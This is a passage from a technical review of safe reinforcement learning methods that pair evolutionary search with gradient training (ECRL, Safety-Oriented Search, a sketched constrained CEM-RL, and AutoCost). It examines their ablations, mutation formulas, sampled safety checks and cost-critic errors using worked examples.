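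IPO may also have been at a disadvantage. It assumes that training starts from a feasible policy, since the logarithm is undefined above the limit. A policy that chose each torque uniformly at random between −1 and 1 would have an average magnitude of 0.5, which is over the 0.4 limit. Hu and colleagues wrote their own versions of IPO and RCPO because the original code was unavailable.

RCPO also did poorly when Gao and colleagues tested it on navigation and locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25, which it often exceeded. Outperforming RCPO is therefore a modest standard for a new constrained method.

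The paper presents its results as learning curves, without a table of final returns and torques or any statistical tests. It mentions five independent runs for each test during training. These could be five separate training runs or five test episodes of one trained policy. If they were test episodes, the results would not show how much the outcome depends on the random initialization, which in ECRL includes the multipliers.

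Average torque is also a limited measure of safety. A robot that applies a torque of 0.8 for half the episode and none for the other half averages 0.4 and meets the limit. A robot that collapses and lies still also meets it. The experiments therefore test whether ECRL can limit average torque, and they include no collisions or other dangerous events that a safe policy must avoid.

### Ranking, penalty or both

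The ablation compared the full method with ordinary ERL and three reduced versions:

| Version | How it ranks actors | Penalty in the critics' target | Constraint buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | Stochastic ranking | None | No |
| Ranking with fixed penalty | Stochastic ranking | 0.001 | No |
| Multipliers only | Return | A multiplier for each actor | Yes |
| Full ECRL | Stochastic ranking | A multiplier for each actor | Yes |

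Ranking alone and multipliers alone both improved on ERL, but neither did well on any robot except Ant, where all versions had similar torque. Full ECRL had the lowest violation on four of the five robots. On Hopper and Swimmer, it was the only version to meet the limit, though its returns were not clearly better than the others'. On Walker2D, its return was nearly 5,000 higher than the other versions' returns, but its torque was still too high.

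The most informative comparison is between multipliers alone and full ECRL, because both use the same kind of penalties and differ only in the ranking. On Hopper and Swimmer, adding torque to the ranking brought the learner within the limit, probably because it keeps more gentle actors in the population, which fills gaps in the critics' data. Hu and colleagues also credit the change in the buffer's contents.

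The poor result for ranking alone is weaker evidence about selection, because in that version the learner has no penalty and ECRL still returns the learner as its final policy. A learner rewarded only for speed can use data from feasible actors to run faster without learning to satisfy the constraint. The constrained cross-entropy method and ACERL build their final policies directly from the ranking, so this result does not count against them. Hu and colleagues could have tested selection more fairly by returning the best feasible actor from the population.

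The version with a fixed penalty adds almost nothing to ranking alone, because its penalty is again a negligible 0.001. Full ECRL differs from that version in the size of the penalty, the variation between actors and the use of the constraint buffer, and the experiment doesn't isolate their effects. The size of the penalty is the simplest explanation for the difference in results, as Kushwaha and colleagues note that a multiplier that is too small can allow violations during learning.

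A version with stochastic ranking and a fixed penalty of about 0.5 would help settle this. If it matched full ECRL, the individual multipliers and the constraint buffer would be unnecessary. If it did worse, some other part of ECRL's penalty scheme would have to explain the gap. Hu and colleagues conclude that the ranking, the multipliers and the buffer are all necessary, but their ablation supports only the claim that a penalised learner did better with torque in the ranking.

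### Follow-up work

The main follow-up is ACERL, which has the same lead author and keeps ECRL's stochastic ranking but not its gradient learner. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* describes ECRL's persistent population and elites as an obstacle to training on several scenarios at once. An actor that became an elite on an easy scenario may not be among the best on a harder one. ACERL avoids this problem by keeping no elites.

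That paper does not include ECRL among its baselines. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, lists ECRL in its references. No independent replication appears to have been published. Anyone attempting one would need to find the population size and P_f in the code, because the ECRL paper gives neither.

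## Reward by gradient, cost by evolution: Safety-Oriented Search

ECRL puts cost into both halves of the hybrid, whereas Safety-Oriented Search (SOS) puts it only in the evolutionary half. *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) introduced the method. An ordinary gradient learner maximises reward and ignores cost. At regular intervals, an evolutionary search tests altered copies of the learner, looking for one that incurs no more cost and earns no less reward than the learner. If it finds one, gradient training continues from that copy's weights. SOS takes its periodic search from genetic soft updates, which *Genetic Soft Updates for Policy Evolution in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2021) used to raise return.

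Cost therefore enters SOS only through the search. Unlike the ranking-only version of ECRL, SOS lets selection change the learner's weights directly.

SOS has no cost limit and no Lagrange multiplier. Marchesini and colleagues avoid both because they found that constrained learners often exceed their cost limits and explore too little to earn good returns.

### One round of the search

During normal training, a cost buffer collects the states in which the learner incurred a cost. Marchesini (2022), in *Enhancing Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the settings for each round:

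1. Draw 250 unsafe states from the cost buffer.
2. Compute how strongly the learner's outputs in those states depend on each of its weights.
3. Make ten copies of the learner and add random noise to their weights, with less noise where the outputs are more sensitive.
4. Run the ten copies and the unchanged learner for 15 episodes each, and record average reward and cost.
5. Discard every copy that earned less than the learner or cost more.
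6. Estimate how often the remaining policies, including the learner, would break a few hand-written safety rules. Continue training from the policy that breaks them least.

For weight θⱼ, the sensitivity in step 2 is

ωⱼ = average of |∂f_k(s)/∂θⱼ| over the unsafe states s and the outputs f_k,

and the mutation in step 3 is

θⱼ ← θⱼ + Gⱼ / max(ωⱼ, 0.01),

where Gⱼ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A weight with a sensitivity of 0.5 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one with a sensitivity of 0.02 receives 5. The floor of 0.01 prevents division by almost zero, but it still allows a standard deviation of 10.

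Steps 5 and 6 can reject the policy with the lowest cost, as in this invented example:

| Policy | Return | Cost | No less reward, no more cost? | Estimated rule violations |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Learner | 20 | 50 | Always kept | 4% |
| Copy A | 21 | 45 | Yes | 3% |
| Copy B | 20 | 30 | Yes | 5% |
| Copy C | 19 | 10 | No | 1% |

Copy A wins. Copy B has a lower cost but breaks the rules more often. Copy C would cut the cost by four-fifths, but it fails because its reward is one point lower than the learner's.

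The acceptance rule suits tasks where the learner could avoid some costs without losing reward. For example, a robot that clips an obstacle on its way to a goal may lose no reward by passing a little wider. The rule is less useful when lowering cost also lowers reward. If a running robot can reduce its torque only by slowing down, no copy that uses less torque passes the test, however far the learner is above the cost limit.

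### Does "safe mutation" mean safer actions?

Marchesini and colleagues call the operator in step 3 a safe mutation. The term comes from Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, where it has nothing to do with physical harm. Random changes to thousands of weights usually wreck what a network has learned, so Lehman and colleagues called a mutation safe if the child still responds much as its parent did. They measured the difference as

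D(δ) = (1/I) Σᵢ ‖f_w(xᵢ) − f_{w+δ}(xᵢ)‖²,

where w is the parent's weights, δ is the mutation and x₁ to x_I are inputs recorded while the parent was running. Dividing the noise on each weight by its sensitivity is a cheap way to keep D small, since it requires no new episodes.

This worked well for its original purpose. In one test, a network with 16 hidden layers had to steer a robot through a maze. Only the version that averages absolute gradients, as SOS does, solved the maze in all 20 runs. Proximal distilled ERL scales its mutations in a similar way.

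Lehman and colleagues point out that the operator ignores reward. It limits how much behaviour changes but does not control the direction of the change. They also tried a directed version, which trained the network to take particular new actions in particular states, but their first experiments with it failed.

SOS changes only the inputs, measuring sensitivity in unsafe states instead of across everything the parent experienced. The formula does not support Marchesini and colleagues' claim that this biases the copies towards different actions near unsafe situations. It uses the gradient of the outputs, not of the cost, and the absolute value discards the sign. The noise is also symmetric, so if one mutation turns the robot away from an obstacle, the opposite mutation is just as likely, and for small changes it turns the robot towards the obstacle by the same amount.

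The formula even seems to change behaviour more in safe states than in unsafe ones. Suppose a robot's steering is w₁h + w₂g, where h measures how close an obstacle is and g is the direction of the goal, and that in the unsafe states h averages 0.9 and g averages 0.1 in magnitude. The weights then have sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.1, so their noise has standard deviations of about 0.11 and 1.0. In a typical unsafe state, the steering changes by about 0.14. In open space, where h = 0 and g might be 0.9, it changes by about 0.9, more than six times as much. The weights of a real network rarely divide so neatly, so the difference would be smaller, but in the same direction.

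Any preference for safer actions must therefore come from selection. The mutation may still help, because a copy can keep its parent's behavior near obstacles, including whatever the parent has learned about avoiding them, and vary its route elsewhere. Such copies might pass the cost test more often than copies with changes everywhere.

The size of the mutations is also puzzling. Marchesini and colleagues plot a policy's actions before and after mutation, and the safe mutation barely changes their distribution while plain Gaussian noise disrupts it. Yet the printed formula adds more noise to the last layer than the plain version does. The hidden units in these networks produce values between −1 and 1, and each last-layer weight affects only one of the simplest robot's two outputs. The weight's average sensitivity is therefore at most 0.5, so its noise has a standard deviation of at least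 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the plain noise if both start from the same setting. The program that produced the plots probably scales the mutation in some further way, which anyone replicating the work would have to recover.

### Estimating rule violations from samples

Step 6 exists because a collision cost is sparse. Two copies may both finish 15 episodes without a collision, although one of them would drive straight into an obstacle that it happened not to meet. Marchesini and colleagues therefore also check the network's decisions against three rules:

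- With an obstacle close in front, turn either way or reverse.
- With obstacles close in front and on the right, turn left or reverse.
- With obstacles close in front and on the left, turn right or reverse.

In the thesis, each rule pairs a region of sensor readings with a condition on the outputs. For the simplest robot, the front rule applies when the forward distance sensors read between 0.7 and 1 and the other sensors are anywhere in their normal range. The steering output must then be below −0.2 or above 0.2, or the speed must be negative. The three rules covered 98.7% of the unsafe states that the robots visited. A policy's violation rate is the share of a rule's region where the policy breaks the condition.

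A formal verifier can compute this rate by bounding the outputs. To find the lowest value a unit can receive, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight, and it repeats this layer by layer. The resulting range includes every possible output but also some impossible ones, so if the whole range satisfies the rule, the region is certainly safe. If part of the range breaks the rule, the verifier splits the region and tries again. This process takes too long to repeat throughout training.

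SOS instead runs the network on 60 sampled inputs and uses the lowest and highest outputs as the bounds. The resulting violation rate differed from the formally verified rate by less than 0.5%, and sampling was more than 73 times faster. Training on one task took a couple of hours, whereas formal verification would have taken more than 48.

The shortcut reverses the direction of the error. Sampled bounds can only be too narrow, because the true extremes may lie between the samples. If 2% of a region leads to a forbidden action, 60 random inputs will all miss that 2% about 30% of the time, and the whole region then counts as safe.

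Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, use an older statistical result that shows how much such a sample can support. If n random inputs all satisfy a rule, then with confidence α at least a fraction R of the region satisfies it, where

1 − Rⁿ = α.

For n = 60 and 95% confidence, R is about 0.951, so up to 4.9% of the region may still break the rule. Reducing that to 0.1% would take about 3,000 samples. The result also assumes that the inputs are drawn at random from the region. SOS draws its samples from the cost buffer, so they represent dangers the learner has already met.

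SOS uses sampled estimates only to choose between policies whose violation rates differ by several percentage points, and they are accurate enough for that. They cannot certify that the selected policy is safe. Even a formal proof would show only that the robot turns or reverses when its sensors report an obstacle, not that it does so in time to avoid a collision.

Writing rules of this kind also requires understanding the robot. Marchesini and colleagues could not easily specify which joint commands make a four-legged robot with 12 joints turn left, so they left out step 6 and chose the accepted copy with the lowest cost.

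*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) uses the estimate in a related way. It samples inputs around the robot's current state and treats the share of rule-breaking decisions as a cost. Unlike a collision signal, this cost is positive before the robot hits anything. Because it is computed at each step, it could be used to train a cost critic as well as to guide selection.

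### Results in Safety Gym

Marchesini and colleagues tested SOS in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. They used six tasks and three robots, with ten random seeds per method. The learner was PPO. The comparison included unconstrained PPO and the constrained methods CPO, Lagrangian PPO and IPO.

PPO achieved high returns by incurring high costs. Lagrangian PPO met the cost limit most reliably, but its returns were often very low because it learned to stand still or drive in circles for stretches of training. CPO and IPO earned more than Lagrangian PPO but exceeded the limit. SOS earned about as much as PPO in most tasks, with costs about as low as Lagrangian PPO's.

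The cost limit in this comparison favours SOS. Marchesini and colleagues set each constrained method's limit to the cost that SOS had reached by the end of training. This is a reasonable way to compare reward at a given cost, but it does not test whether SOS can meet a limit chosen in advance, as a CMDP requires, because SOS matches a limit taken from its own result automatically. The other methods also had to aim for a cost that might be unusually hard for them to reach, while SOS had no target.

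Tuning may also have helped Safety-Oriented Search. Marchesini and colleagues chose the search settings after trials in the goal-reaching environments, and four of the six tasks are goal-reaching. They ran most of the baselines with their published settings, although they had to write and tune their own version of IPO.

Safety came without loss of return on some tasks but not all. On the four-legged robot, SOS matched the return of CPO at a much lower cost. Marchesini and Amato (2022), in *Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated that task without the rule check and added one in which a small wheeled robot navigates indoors. On the indoor task, PPO had both a higher return and a higher cost than the version with the safe mutation. SOS also lowered cost with a similar return when it used TD3 instead of PPO on two of the Safety Gym tasks.

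The search added 4 ± 2% to training time, a figure that depends on running all the policies in parallel. Each round takes 11 × 15 = 165 episodes. The learning curves count this extra experience, so the comparison with PPO is fair in that respect. But on a single physical robot, the episodes would run one after another, and many would use untested copies of the policy near real obstacles. Marchesini and colleagues therefore list access to a simulator among the method's requirements.

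### What the ablations can separate

Marchesini and colleagues tested SOS with parts removed on one task, in which the simplest robot drives to a goal. Two versions changed the mutation: one used plain Gaussian noise, and the other scaled the noise by sensitivity but measured sensitivity in arbitrary states. Both ended with lower returns and higher costs than PPO without search.

The second result is the best evidence for using the cost buffer, because that version differs from SOS mainly in the states where it measures sensitivity. It suggests that the choice of states matters, at least on this task. It doesn't establish that the mutation produces safer actions on average, since it is equally consistent with the full method protecting existing behaviour near obstacles and selection accounting for the rest of the effect.

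Marchesini and Amato conclude that the mutation alone is enough to bias policies towards safety. But their method accepts only copies with a lower cost and no less reward, so the experiment doesn't test the mutation alone. One direct test would be to create many copies with each operator and compare their average costs before selection. Another test would be to keep the safe mutation but select copies by reward only.

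Removing the rule check had a milder effect. SOS still did better than the baselines when it picked the lowest-cost copy as the winner, though the full version improved earlier in training. Much of the benefit therefore comes from selecting by measured cost, and the method remains usable where nobody can write the rules.

### Can the search make the learner worse?

Marchesini and colleagues argue that in the worst case SOS matches its gradient learner, because the search never replaces a policy with one that scored worse. This does not hold over the whole of training, since in their own ablations two versions of the search ended with lower return and higher cost than plain PPO.

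The argument holds only for the scores measured at the moment of replacement, and those scores are noisy. PPO then resumes from a different policy, with a critic trained to predict the old policy's returns, and it may reach a worse result than it would have without the replacement.

The gradient updates can also undo a safety gain, because they optimize only reward. Suppose the learner has a return of 20 and a cost of 50, and the search replaces it with a copy that has the same return and a cost of 40. PPO training then produces a faster route past the obstacles, which raises the return to 22 and the cost to 48. The next search compares its copies with this new learner and accepts one with a return of 22 and a cost of 47. Both replacements satisfied the rule, but the cost has risen from 40 to 47. If the search found the policy with a cost of 40 again, it would reject it because its return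 of 20 is now too low.

In the published runs, cost fell substantially over training, so later gradient steps did not cancel the gains. These tasks may often allow a route that is both safe and fast, and a learner already on such a route would gain little reward by leaving it. Where a dangerous shortcut earns more reward, each stretch of PPO training would pull the policy back towards it. A penalty in the learner's reward would weaken that pull, but Marchesini and colleagues did not test SOS with a constrained learner.

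A designer with a fixed limit d would also need a different acceptance rule. While the learner's cost is above d, the search would have to accept copies with lower cost even if their return is also lower, as the constrained cross-entropy method does when too few policies are feasible. Once the learner is within the limit, the search could accept any copy with a higher return and a cost at or below d. This rule would let SOS trade reward for safety, but the claim that SOS never reduces the learner's return would no longer hold.

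## Adding a cost critic and feasibility ranking to CEM-RL

A constrained CEM-RL would use a cost critic to guide the five actors that take gradient steps, and a ranking that includes cost to select which of the ten actors shape the next Gaussian. Because both gradient training and selection would account for cost, gradient training would be less likely than in SOS to undo the safety gains of selection.

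No one appears to have published a version of CEM-RL with a cost critic and feasibility ranking. Sigaud compares 16 hybrids that evolve policies, four of which use the cross-entropy method, but none of the features compared concerns constraints. ECRL is the most similar method, but it builds on ERL. *Data Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* applies the cross-entropy method to a CMDP, but its method learns only from existing data. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) uses a cost critic in a constrained cross-entropy search, but searches over action sequences rather than policies. The design below combines published components that have not been reported as tested together, and its examples are calculations rather than experimental results.

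### One generation with a cost critic

A constrained generation could run as follows:

1. Draw ten actors from the Gaussian and set five aside.
2. For each of the other five in turn, train the reward critics and the cost critics on the replay buffer, then move the actor along ∇ₐ(Q_R − λQ_C).
3. Run all ten actors for an episode. Store the reward and cost of every step separately, and record each actor's return R and total cost C.
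4. Rank the actors and refit the Gaussian to the top five.
5. Run the actor at the new mean, and raise or lower λ according to its measured cost.

Step 5 is needed because CEM-RL has no permanent learner whose cost could be used to update λ. The mean actor is the natural substitute, since it serves as the result of the search. Pourchot and Sigaud already ran it for ten episodes after every generation to plot their learning curves, so a constrained version would only have to record cost in those episodes.

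For cost, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, so the target should use the higher of two critics' estimates, where TD3 uses the lower for reward:

y_C = c + γ max(Q′_C1(s′, π′(s′)), Q′_C2(s′, π′(s′))).

The cost term in the gradient could instead penalise the policy only when predicted cost exceeds a threshold ε. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) does this using either the average of max(0, Q_C − ε) or the excess of the average Q_C over ε. The paper treats the two as consistent, but they can differ. If half the predictions are 15 and half are 35, with a threshold of 25, the first penalty is 5 and the second is 0. A CMDP limits average cost, so the first penalty is stricter than the constraint requires.

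Either form needs a threshold on the same scale as the critic's estimates. If a total cost of 25 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the cost per step is 0.025 and the discounted future cost at γ = 0.99 is 2.5. A threshold of 25 would therefore allow ten times the intended cost.

### Three rankings of the same ten actors

Suppose the limit d is 25. After step 3, the five gradient-trained actors each have a return of 900 and a cost of 20, and the five untrained actors each have a return of 1,000 and a cost of 40. The cost critic has brought the trained actors under the limit, and what happens next depends on how the actors are ranked.

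| Ranking | Trained actors | Untrained actors | Elites |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Return | 900 | 1,000 | Untrained |
| Return − λ × cost, λ = 4 | 820 | 840 | Untrained |
| Return − λ × cost, λ = 6 | 780 | 760 | Trained |
| Feasibility first | Feasible | 15 over the limit | Trained |

Ranking by return discards every feasible actor. ERL's learner would keep its weights even if it ranked poorly, but CEM-RL drops the rejected actors and starts the next five from new samples around the unsafe mean. The critics keep what they have learned, but each new group of actors has to repeat the move towards safety within a single generation.

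With a penalty, the trained actors rank higher when 900 − 20λ > 1,000 − 40λ, which means λ > 5. If the penalty applied only to cost above the limit, the condition would be 900 > 1,000 − 15λ, or λ > 6.7.

The multiplier λ may take many generations to pass 5. The untrained actors are drawn around the old mean, so the mean's cost is probably about 40, which is 15 over the limit. At the learning rate Hu and colleagues used in ECRL, λ would grow by 0.00015 per generation and need more than 33,000 generations to pass 5, while a million steps allow about 100. At η = 0.02, λ would pass 5 after 17 generations, but the new mean's cost would then be about 20, and λ would start to fall. Within about two generations it would drop below 5 again, and any fast, high-cost actors still in the population would return to the top of the ranking. The oscillation common in Lagrangian methods would then appear as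 abrupt changes in which actors survive selection.

Feasibility-first ranking, the rule used in the constrained cross-entropy method, ranks the trained actors without using λ. The multiplier then affects only the gradient, where a poor value does less damage. If λ is too low, the trained actors exceed the cost limit and rank below any feasible untrained ones. Too high a value lowers their returns, so they rank below feasible actors that earn more. A designer could give the five trained actors different multipliers, such as 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30, and use the ranking to select the useful ones. With separate reward and cost critics, this would not mix penalties as ECRL does. The rule still tends to stall when the only feasible actors barely move.

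With several constraints, the ranking also has to define what counts as a smaller violation. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) ranks policies by how many constraints they break, then by total violation, and ranks by reward only among feasible ones. An actor that breaks one limit by 10 therefore ranks above an actor that breaks two limits by 1 each. (The printed pseudocode sorts in descending order, which would pick the worst violators.)

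### Five actors trained by the same critics

In the ten-actor example, feasibility-first ranking builds the next Gaussian entirely from actors trained by the same critics. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Double Buffers CEM-TD3*, identify shared critics as a weakness of CEM-RL even without constraints. If the critic's value estimate peaks at two actions, each actor moves towards the nearer one, so five different actors can end up with only two kinds of behaviour.

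Their method creates three new actors per generation and pairs each with its own critic, all trained on independent samples from one replay buffer. They measured diversity as the average squared difference between two actors' actions in the same states, and it stayed higher than in CEM-RL throughout training. A constrained version could also pair each actor with its own cost critic. The critics would still share a buffer, so none of them could learn about a danger that is missing from the data.

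Their other change, a store of ten past actors, is harder to combine with a constraint. A new actor that scores higher than half the stored ones replaces the worst, and stored scores are multiplied by a factor α each generation so that old actors are gradually replaced. This works for positive returns. But with λ = 50, an actor with a return of 900 and a cost of 20 scores −100, and a factor of 0.9 would raise that to −90, so the scores of old actors like this one would rise each generation. Feasibility-first ranking has no single score to shrink. A designer could shrink only the return, or remove actors after a fixed number of generations.

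### When feasible elites average to an infeasible mean

A ranking can guarantee at most that the elites were feasible when the method ran them. CEM-RL then averages their weights into a new policy, which the method has not run.

Suppose a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and a single weight w sets how far it steers. At w = −0.6 it passes on the left, at w = 0.6 it passes on the right, and between −0.4 and 0.4 it hits the obstacle. If one elite passes on each side, their mean weight is 0, and a robot using that weight hits the obstacle. With five elites, the mean is −0.12 if three pass on the left and −0.36 if four do, and both values still cause a collision. The mean is safe only when all five elites pass on the same side.

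Zhu and colleagues' account of shared critics makes such a split plausible. In their illustration, three of the five trained actors move to one peak of the critic's estimate and two move to the other. If passing left and passing right are both good routes, the critics will have a peak for each.

The search can recover from this. If the old mean was 0, refitting in the three-against-two case gives a mean of −0.12 and a standard deviation of at least 0.6, so slightly more than half of the next untrained draws miss the obstacle. Eventually, all the elites will fall on one side by chance, and the mean will move there. Until then, CEM-RL would return an infeasible policy, even if every elite in every generation was feasible.

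Averaging would be safe if expected cost were a convex function of the weights, because then

J_C(Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢJ_C(zᵢ) ≤ d,

where the zᵢ are the elites and the wᵢ are their factors in the refit. Nothing makes this true of neural networks. Even two networks that both pass on the left may have an average that steers somewhere else, much as ordinary crossover can produce a child that behaves like neither parent.

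The same problem affects planners. The constrained cross-entropy planner in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) searches over action sequences and outputs the mean sequence after the last iteration. Its pseudocode has no separate check of that sequence's cost.

The most direct remedy is to test the mean. Testing it for ten episodes per generation would double the number of episodes, although a designer could test only the means that might become the final policy. If a mean fails, the method can keep the last one that passed. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in a planner, which keeps the best candidate found so far (the incumbent) while the Gaussian keeps changing.

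Another response to a failed test is to shorten the step. If the old mean was −0.6 and the elites average −0.12, a full step collides, as does a half step to −0.36, but a quarter step to −0.48 passes. This keeps the mean feasible as far as the tests can detect, but it requires a feasible starting mean and new episodes for every attempt.

Deploying an elite instead of the mean avoids the averaging, because the elite is a policy that has been run. It would still need fresh test episodes, since its rank may be based on a single episode. Deploying an elite also leaves the Gaussian unchanged, so it may go on producing actors that hit the obstacle. To address this, the method could refit the Gaussian only to elites that behave like the top-ranked one, judged, for example, by comparing their actions in the same states, as Zhu and colleagues did. This would deliberately select one side of the obstacle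 and lose some diversity.

### Screening actors before they run

So far, the cost critic has only supplied gradients. It could also estimate each new actor's cost before the actor runs, so that the method can reject actors that look dangerous. Suppose 40% of new actors are unsafe, and this screening rejects three-quarters of the unsafe actors and a tenth of the safe ones. Of 20 candidates, about two unsafe and eleven safe actors would pass. A generation of ten drawn from these would contain between one and two unsafe actors on average, instead of four without screening.

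No published test of this screen in CEM-RL exists either, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, did the equivalent with a reward critic in ERL. They estimated an actor's fitness as

f = (1/k) Σⱼ Q(sⱼ, π(sⱼ)),

where s₁ to s_k are up to 50,000 recent states from the replay buffer. They used the estimate in two ways. In the replacement version, each generation had a 60% chance of relying on the critic alone, with no episodes for the population. In the preselection version, the critic chose nine actors from an enlarged group of 20, the best actor so far joined them, and all ten ran. Selection then used their measured returns.

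The table shows the steps, in millions, that each version of ERL needed to reach a target return, averaged over six runs.

| Task | Target return | ERL | Replacement | Preselection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 5,000 | 4.27 | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,000 | 4.09 | 2.57 | 1.76 |
| Hopper | 2,500 | 2.52 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 2,000 | 3.57 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reacher | −5 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
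| Swimmer | 300 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 1.03 |

Preselection saved more than half the steps on every task except Swimmer. The default version failed on Swimmer, so Wang and colleagues had to generate the extra candidates from the best evolved actor instead of the gradient learner. When they added the critic to proximal distilled ERL, Swimmer needed 1.49 million steps with replacement and 3.57 million with preselection, compared with 0.74 million without the critic. The critic's gradient had already pushed CEM-RL in the wrong direction on this task, and the critic was also unreliable for choosing which actors to run.

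The critic's ranking of actors agreed only weakly with their measured returns early in training and improved later. A cost screen would therefore be least reliable in the first generations, when unsafe actors are probably most common. Without a rule that kept the best measured actor in the population, both versions improved quickly and then dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to biased estimates for the elites.

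The formula has a further weakness for cost, because Q_C(s, a) predicts the cost of taking action a once and then following the policy the critic was trained on, not the cost of following the new actor for the whole episode. An actor that steers slightly towards a wall at every step will reach the wall, but it gets a low estimate in every state because one such step followed by a competent policy incurs almost no cost. The states also come from other actors' episodes and may not include those the new actor would visit.

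A critic that overestimates danger reduces the risk of accepting an unsafe actor. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure, and uses it both to update the policy and to restrict exploration. The upper bound on cost that Wu and colleagues compute from several critics would serve a similar purpose. Both methods would also reject more safe actors, and a very strict screen might leave too few candidates to fill a generation.

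### Shared errors and independent checks

Feasibility-first ranking is poorly suited to using a critic's cost estimates in place of episodes. Suppose the critic underestimates every actor's total cost by 16. In the ten-actor example, the trained actors appear to cost 4 and the untrained ones 24. All ten look feasible, so the ranking compares returns and selects the five untrained actors, whose true cost is 40. A penalty with λ = 6 would still select the trained actors, because subtracting the same amount from every cost leaves the order unchanged.

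*DeepJEPA* (2026) provides a way to measure this sensitivity, using the gap in score between the last elite and the first candidate outside the elites in a cross-entropy search. If every score changes by less than half that gap, the elites stay the same. When the ten actors are ranked by cost alone, the gap is 20, so errors below 10 do not change the elites. The feasibility test has a smaller margin, since an overestimate of just over 5 makes a trained actor look infeasible.

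*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* criticises the constrained cross-entropy method for ignoring errors in estimated cost. The criticism applies to planners, which predict the cost of each candidate. Wen and Topcu ran their policies and measured the cost, so their ranking had sampling noise but no critic error. The paper's own planner adds up predicted costs over a short horizon, uses a cost critic for costs beyond it, and adjusts the safety threshold using current cost estimates for its own policy.

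Gradient training makes the cost critic's errors more harmful to selection. A trained actor has taken up to 10,000 gradient steps towards actions with low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only because the critic is wrong. Suppose such an actor has a true cost of 40 but an estimated cost of 20. The same error that attracted the gradient also lets the actor pass a screen set at 25. Untrained actors have not moved towards the critic's errors, so the screen is likely to be more accurate for that half of the population.

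Running an actor for an episode provides a second safety check, whose errors have a different source from the critic's. If the critic misses 20% of unsafe actors and an independent measurement would miss 10% of those, 2% of unsafe actors pass both checks. Using the critic twice leaves the figure at 20%. This supports the order that Wang and colleagues used in preselection, where the critic's estimates determine which actors run and the measured results determine which survive. Some unsafe actors still run, so the method is unsuitable for hardware on which a single violation is unacceptable.

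Measured costs can also correct the critic. *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes VFS, which perturbs a critic to make a population of critics, then keeps the one whose predictions are closest to returns measured in complete episodes. A constrained CEM-RL could do the same for cost, since every generation supplies ten measured costs to compare with predictions. The measured and predicted costs should use the same discounting, or the comparison will show a bias that isn't there. A critic whose predictions are 16 too low for every actor still ranks the actors perfectly, so the comparison should include average error as well as rank agreement.

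These comparisons cover only the actors that passed the screen. If the critic underestimates an actor's cost, the episode reveals the error and provides data that helps correct it. But a safe actor that the critic wrongly rejects is never run, so similar actors may be rejected again in the next generation. Running a few rejected actors in a simulator would reveal wrong rejections without endangering a real robot.

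## Evolving the cost function: AutoCost

AutoCost applies selection to cost functions instead of policies. An evolutionary search generates extra cost functions, a constrained gradient method trains policies under each one, and the search keeps those whose policies violate the original constraint least. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) designed AutoCost for a cost limit of zero, which means the robot should never enter a hazard. Unlike in ERL, selection cannot undo what the gradient steps have learned, because it never changes a policy's weights.

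### Why a limit of zero fails

Tairan He and colleagues trained CPO and Lagrangian PPO on a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot drives to goals among hazards. The cost at each step is the robot's depth inside a hazard, or zero if it is outside. Both methods brought the average cost per episode down to about 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but neither reached zero when the limit was zero, even after about 15 million steps.

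*AutoCost* attributes the failure to the cost function, which penalizes the learner only after it reaches a hazard. A policy that stopped violating the constraint would therefore also lose the signal that kept it safe. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) had made the same argument in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

CPO and PPO are especially prone to this because they discard old data. In the AutoCost experiments, each update used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. If a policy enters a hazard in one episode out of 100, about 74% of these batches contain no cost. The cost critic then trains only on zeros, and the update depends only on reward. An off-policy learner like the one in ERL keeps old violations in its replay buffer, so it should forget them more slowly.

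Measured cost is never negative, so with a limit of zero the usual update can raise the Lagrange multiplier λ but never lower it. A larger λ does not solve the problem, because in a batch without violations it multiplies a cost signal close to zero.

He and colleagues first tried to fix this by hand, either by setting the limit below zero or by basing the cost on the distance to the nearest hazard:

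| Change | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of −0.1 | Almost no violations, much lower reward | Little different from a limit of 0 |
| Limit of −1 | No violations, much lower reward | Little different from a limit of 0 |
| Cost equal to any distance moved towards the hazard | No violations, lower reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
| The same, but moving away gives a negative cost | Violations remain | Violations remain |
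| Cost of 1 for any step that does not move away | No violations, very low reward | Almost no violations, very low reward |

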